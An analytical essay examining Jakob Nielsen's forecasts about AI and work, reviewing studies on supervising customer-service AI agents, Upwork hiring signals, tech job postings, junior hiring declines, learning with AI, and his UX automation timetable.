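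Nielsen's other evidence on supervision is a second experiment at Alibaba, described by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, 302 of 647 Taobao workers, chosen at random, began supervising an AI agent that answered standard questions by itself. They still handled other chats themselves, while the remaining workers handled every chat. Supervisors could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software transferred a chat to them if it detected an upset customer or a problem the agent couldn't solve.

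The agent could take on only 5.8% of chats. Those chats became about 17% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points on the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they switched away less often. To see when supervision worked, the researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

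| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Rating, compared with human-only chats | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software detected an upset customer | 9% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

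Nielsen concluded that the outcome depended on the supervisor's timing and judgment, since results were better when workers stepped in early than when they waited until a customer was upset. But in the 44% of chats with a problem the agent could not handle, workers also waited for the software, and ratings did not fall. Ratings dropped almost as much when the agent finished alone as when the software detected an upset customer. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating, which a supervisor's timing would not change.

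The comparison for upset customers is also unfair to the supervisors. The researchers matched chats partly on the mood of the customer's first message, so they compared conversations that had already gone wrong with ones that started similarly but often went well. Some of the difference would appear even if every supervisor had done an excellent job. The supervisors did put less effort into these chats after taking over, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, but the researchers think this was because the supervisors saw little chance of rescuing the chats.

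Nielsen also took the experiment as evidence that people differ in their skill at oversight, as they do in production. That is likely, but the researchers compared types of chats, not strong and weak supervisors. A direct test would rank workers by how well they do a job unaided, give AI agents to a random half, and check whether the gap between strong and weak workers is larger with the agents or without them.

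### Whether judgment stays scarce

Nielsen's forecast also requires AI to remain worse than skilled people at judgment. He raised the main objection himself with his example of chess, where a human partner now only weakens the computer. If AI learns to evaluate other kinds of work as well as it evaluates chess positions, the best human judges will lose their advantage, as the best producers did.

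One study he cited to support the forecast fits this objection better. In a 2024 experiment, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did no better than the others, and GPT-4 alone outscored both groups by about 16 percentage points. Nielsen took this as a sign that people need judgment about when to defer to AI. But if the AI alone is that much better, the best policy is nearly always to defer, and a weak physician can do that as easily as a strong one.

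Diagnosing written cases and playing chess both have right answers, but many decisions at work do not. Nielsen's guess that human judgment will keep its value until at least 2030 covers only organizations where goals are political, data are ambiguous and a named person must answer for the result. The first two conditions are reasons to think people may still judge better than AI. Accountability is not, because an organization might want a person to sign off even on decisions that AI makes better. It would then be paying that person to take responsibility, and someone with the best judgment would have no particular advantage over anyone else willing to sign.

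## Evidence on hiring, pay and learning

A skill usually pays well only if few people have it. David Autor, an economist at MIT, illustrated this in a 2024 essay by comparing air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that prevent deadly collisions, but controllers in the United States earn about four times as much. Controllers need years of preparation, whereas almost any adult can become a crossing guard with very little training. If AI let anyone direct air traffic safely, the work would be just as important but would probably pay less.

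Autor nevertheless hopes that AI will help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do expert work. Nurses, for example, could make some decisions that only doctors make now, though he thinks they would still need training to use AI's advice safely. Nielsen expects competence to become a commodity, so standardized that buyers choose on price alone.

Autor and Nielsen both expect more people to be able to do expert work, but they differ on who benefits. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and a less trained worker earns $20. If AI lets the less trained worker do the expert's job and competition lowers the pay for that job to $40, the less trained worker's pay doubles and the expert's falls by a third. If competition lowers it to $20, the less trained worker gains nothing and buyers get all the benefit. Autor hopes for something like the first outcome. Nielsen predicts that the price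 of competent work will fall toward the cost of running the AI, which would be worse for workers than the second. The outcome depends largely on whether people buy much more expert work once it is cheaper.

### Profiles and prices on Upwork

Nielsen's evidence that buyers already treat competence as a commodity comes from a study of freelancers. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short jobs such as translating a document or designing a logo. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

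Clients on Upwork can't observe a freelancer's skill directly, so they rely on *human capital signals*: self-descriptions, credentials (such as degrees and past jobs), and reputation from earlier contracts. They also see the freelancer's hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the profile text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. For each quarter, they fitted a statistical model that uses these numbers, the rest of the profile and the hourly rate to predict how much work each freelancer gets.

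Next, they split each prediction into contributions from self-description, credentials, reputation and price. For example, they calculated the contribution of credentials by comparing predictions with and without credentials for every combination of the other three factors, then averaging the differences. The four contributions, which can be positive or negative, add up to the difference between a freelancer's predicted demand and the average freelancer's.

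Finally, they compared how these contributions changed after the release of ChatGPT in job categories where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, and in categories where it can do little, such as audio production. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all categories equally, such as a general slowdown on Upwork. The table shows the change in the category most exposed to AI relative to an unexposed one.

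| Measure | Whole period after ChatGPT | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Nielsen wrote that hiring in exposed categories "now weights human capital 7.8% less" and price 1.1% more. These figures are changes in the level of predicted demand, measured on a logarithmic scale, not changes in each factor's share of influence on clients' choices. The contribution of human capital signals fell by 0.082 on that scale and that of price rose by 0.011, for a net fall of 0.071, while contracts fell by 0.073. The two figures therefore mostly divide up the fall in contracts that Nielsen reported separately.

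Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total follows mechanically from the fall in contracts, but they consider its division informative because the decline is spread over all three kinds of signal while price moves the other way. A simpler explanation for the spread is that a translator's title, past jobs and earlier contracts all mention translation. Once translators get less work, the model associates those mentions with fewer contracts, and all three contributions fall. This would happen even if clients still chose between two translators exactly as before.

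The rise in price's contribution is harder to explain this way, but it may not mean that clients in exposed categories care more about price. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who charged more got more work. If that advantage faded across Upwork, price's contribution would rise for cheap freelancers in every category, and most in the categories with the lowest rates.

The shrinking lead of freelancers with strong profiles is better evidence for Nielsen's view, because it compares people with stronger and weaker signals. But Siddiq and Zhang's measure of demand can produce this result by itself. They used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, which let them include quarters with no contracts, more than half of their data. On this scale, a freelancer who drops from 20 contracts to 10 loses 0.65, while one who drops from 2 to 1 loses 0.41, so the gap between them appears to narrow even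 though both lost half their work. Since freelancers with strong profiles started with more contracts, an equal percentage loss for everyone in exposed categories would look like a shrinking premium for skill.

The result is also less certain than Nielsen suggested. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the AI exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce their results. Nielsen reported that no shuffle reproduced both the fall in all three human capital contributions and the rise in price. He did not report that in 35% of shuffles, the lead of strong profiles changed by at least as much as it did with the real scores, or that the figure was 17% for the final year. Both this lead and the lead of higher-priced freelancers fell by as much as observed in 4.4% of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5% for the final year. The evidence that clients now care less about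 skill is therefore suggestive, and strongest for the most recent quarters.

The data also come from one platform and a single snapshot of profiles in March 2026. The researchers reconstructed freelancers' reputation for each quarter, but otherwise the model predicts hiring in 2021 from what freelancers wrote about themselves up to five years later. The sample leaves out people who closed their accounts and people who had no contract in 2022. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes work moving to cheaper, less experienced freelancers, but the sample excludes anyone who started on Upwork after 2022.

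Siddiq and Zhang also did not find that competent work has become cheaper. They measured a premium in contracts, not pay, and individual freelancers' hourly rates changed little over time compared with the differences between freelancers. If competence were already a commodity, those rates should eventually fall.

### More experience, fewer skills

In September 2026, Nielsen cited an analysis of 75 million tech job postings by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the average number of skills in a posting fell 25%, from 28.8 to 21.6. The average experience requirement rose 5%, from 4.62 to 4.85 years. He concluded that employers want fewer production skills, which AI can supply, and more of the judgment that people gain from experience.

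This seems to conflict with his reading of the Upwork data, in which clients give less weight to work history and reputation. Both could be true, because an Upwork client usually buys one finished piece of work, while an employer hires someone who must also decide what to do next. Experience might then become less valuable in production tasks and more valuable in judgment tasks, as Nielsen predicts.

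But the increase in required experience is less than three months, and Nielsen noted that it had begun before 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* reports that the share of tech postings that required at least five years of experience rose from 37% to 42% between 2022 and 2025. Employers can be choosier when jobs are scarce, regardless of AI.

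The average can also rise without any employer asking for more experience, if junior jobs make up a smaller share of postings. For example, if junior postings ask for one year of experience and senior ones for six, the average rises from 4.62 to 4.85 years when the junior share falls from 28% to 23%. Something like this may be happening in the United States, where entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026 while senior ones rose by 14.7%, according to figures from the job site Indeed in *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

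The shorter skill lists are just as ambiguous. Employers may want fewer skills, or they may have stopped listing the ones they take for granted. They may also be using AI to write the postings, which makes them more generic, according to a study by Wiles and Horton that Siddiq and Zhang cite.

### Junior hiring

A fall in junior hiring would matter more for inequality than anything the experiments on AI and productivity measured. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts that AI narrows the gap between people doing the same task, but points out that juniors and seniors usually do different tasks. At a law firm, a new associate drafts memos while a partner advises clients. An experiment in which both draft memos may show that the associate gains more from AI, but it can't show whether the firm will still hire an associate to draft them.

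If a company stops hiring beginners, the skill gap between its workers can look smaller because those who remain are more alike. But the people it would have hired are worse off.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for this effect in the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

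Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior job postings at firms that had adopted AI, but they did not find senior tasks moving into those postings. If AI were letting less experienced people do expert work, as Autor hopes it will, these firms should have started giving juniors some of that work.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much, which raises doubts about how much of it AI itself caused. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline might be temporary.

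*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds a similar pattern among young workers, using records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the most exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

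Young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. This fits Nielsen's view that AI supplies production skills more easily than judgment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have so far adjusted hiring rather than base pay, so there is little sign yet of the falling price of competence that Nielsen predicts.

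Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. Researchers also disagree about whether juniors are a special case. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI was not the main reason for falling early-career employment in Denmark.

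Remote work is another possible cause, because the jobs most exposed to AI can often be done from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work and still found the gap.

Overall inequality could rise or fall even if firms hire fewer junior workers. Lichtinger notes that AI can also make it easier to enter well-paid occupations, which would increase competition for those jobs and reduce the pay of people already in them. In the economic model he built with Hosseini, easier entry narrows pay differences, while the predicted productivity gains widen them.

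### Learning with and without AI

If employers hire fewer juniors, those who do get jobs need to learn as much as possible on the job. But workers can use AI to match an expert's output without having the expert's knowledge. For *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 adults to solve a business problem, some with AI and some without. Without AI, more educated people outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three quarters smaller. But a gap reappeared in a follow-up exercise without AI.

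The experiment suggests only that brief help with a task does not replace years of education. People with more education would probably have done better on the follow-up even if nobody had ever used AI, so the result is not evidence of *deskilling*, a loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool.

In September 2026, Nielsen criticized what he called "confiscation studies", in which researchers give people an AI tool, take it away and report that they perform worse. He argued that nobody judges carpenters by how well they drive nails without a hammer, and that office workers will keep their AI. He compared the concern about lost skills to the 1970s fear that calculators would ruin students' mathematics. People now rarely add long columns of numbers by hand, but they still need to notice when a budget is wrong.

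He was criticizing an experiment by Shang Wu and colleagues in which 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional help, then alone again. The help came from a program that revealed the correct position of one puzzle piece at a time. Everyone improved, but those who used the help improved less. People learned more if they reasoned longer before asking for help, while the number of requests made no clear difference.

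Nielsen is right that performance without AI is a poor measure of what someone can produce at work. The calculator comparison is weaker, because calculators almost never make mistakes and AI often does. Workers who direct AI must notice those mistakes, which may require some of the knowledge they would need to do the work themselves. A test without AI can show whether they have that knowledge.

In career advice from July 2026, Nielsen said that juniors had traditionally learned judgment by doing the routine work that AI now does. He urged companies to replace that training with structured critique, shadowing of senior staff and graded reviews of AI output, and warned that they would otherwise have no senior staff in ten years. If routine work teaches judgment, it matters how much people learn from that work when AI does most of it. Researchers can partly measure this by testing people without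 AI.

A randomized experiment published by Shen and Tamkin in January 2026 comes closer to testing the skills Nielsen cares about. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Nielsen could call this another confiscation study, since nobody could use AI on the quiz. But the gap was largest on questions about debugging, which programmers need when an AI's code fails.

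Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, while those who had it write the code scored poorly. This is similar to Wu's finding about reasoning before asking for help. Both experiments were short, so they cannot show whether people who delegate to AI would catch up after months on the job.

*Generative AI at Work* provides more encouraging evidence over a longer period. Support workers improved faster with an AI assistant, and when it went offline they were still more productive than before they had it. They may have learned from its suggestions as they would from a colleague's. Junior workers have less to learn from an AI agent that finishes a job alone.

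### Nielsen's advice and timetable for UX workers

In July 2026, Nielsen advised UX workers to sell decisions with measurable results, such as a redesigned checkout that increased sales, rather than deliverables like screen designs, which AI can produce cheaply. He also told them to take charge of evaluating AI's work and to do original research with real users, since AI could not observe a company's customers for them. He warned freelancers not to cut their rates, because they could never be cheaper than a $20-a-month subscription.

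Four months later, his forecasts implied that much of this advice would soon be outdated. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, Nielsen (2026) argued that AI masters tasks in order of how easily someone can check the results. His timetable follows.

| Year | What Nielsen expects AI to do in UX |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Draft screens for experts to revise |
| 2027 | Produce variations within a company's design system |
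| 2028 | Run whole user studies |
| 2029 | Predict usability problems |
| 2030 | Do all work with a checkable result |

Nielsen expects that by 2030 the only jobs left for people will be deciding what is worth doing and getting the team to agree on it. If he is right, original user research will protect UX workers for about two years, and much of evaluation will protect them for three or four. AI already does some of the research. Nielsen cited a study in which AI interviews matched the depth of professionals' interviews at about a fifth of the cost. In a much smaller test, however, the AI talked too much and left participants only 34% of the talking time.

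Nielsen has also narrowed the set of skills he expects to remain valuable. In *Use the AI Transition Period to Transition Your Career* (June 2025), he told UX workers to develop agency, judgment and persuasion. In the 2026 timetable, he reserves only agency and persuasion for people. Deciding what is worth doing still takes judgment, but AI can choose the best of ten designs if someone can measure which one works best.

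The two remaining jobs may not go to designers, because product managers already decide what a team should build and persuade others to support it. In November 2026, Rachitsky reported in *State of the tech job market* that demand for designers at tech companies was at a record low, while product managers seemed to be doing best. UX workers who follow Nielsen's advice may therefore compete with product managers for the same jobs.
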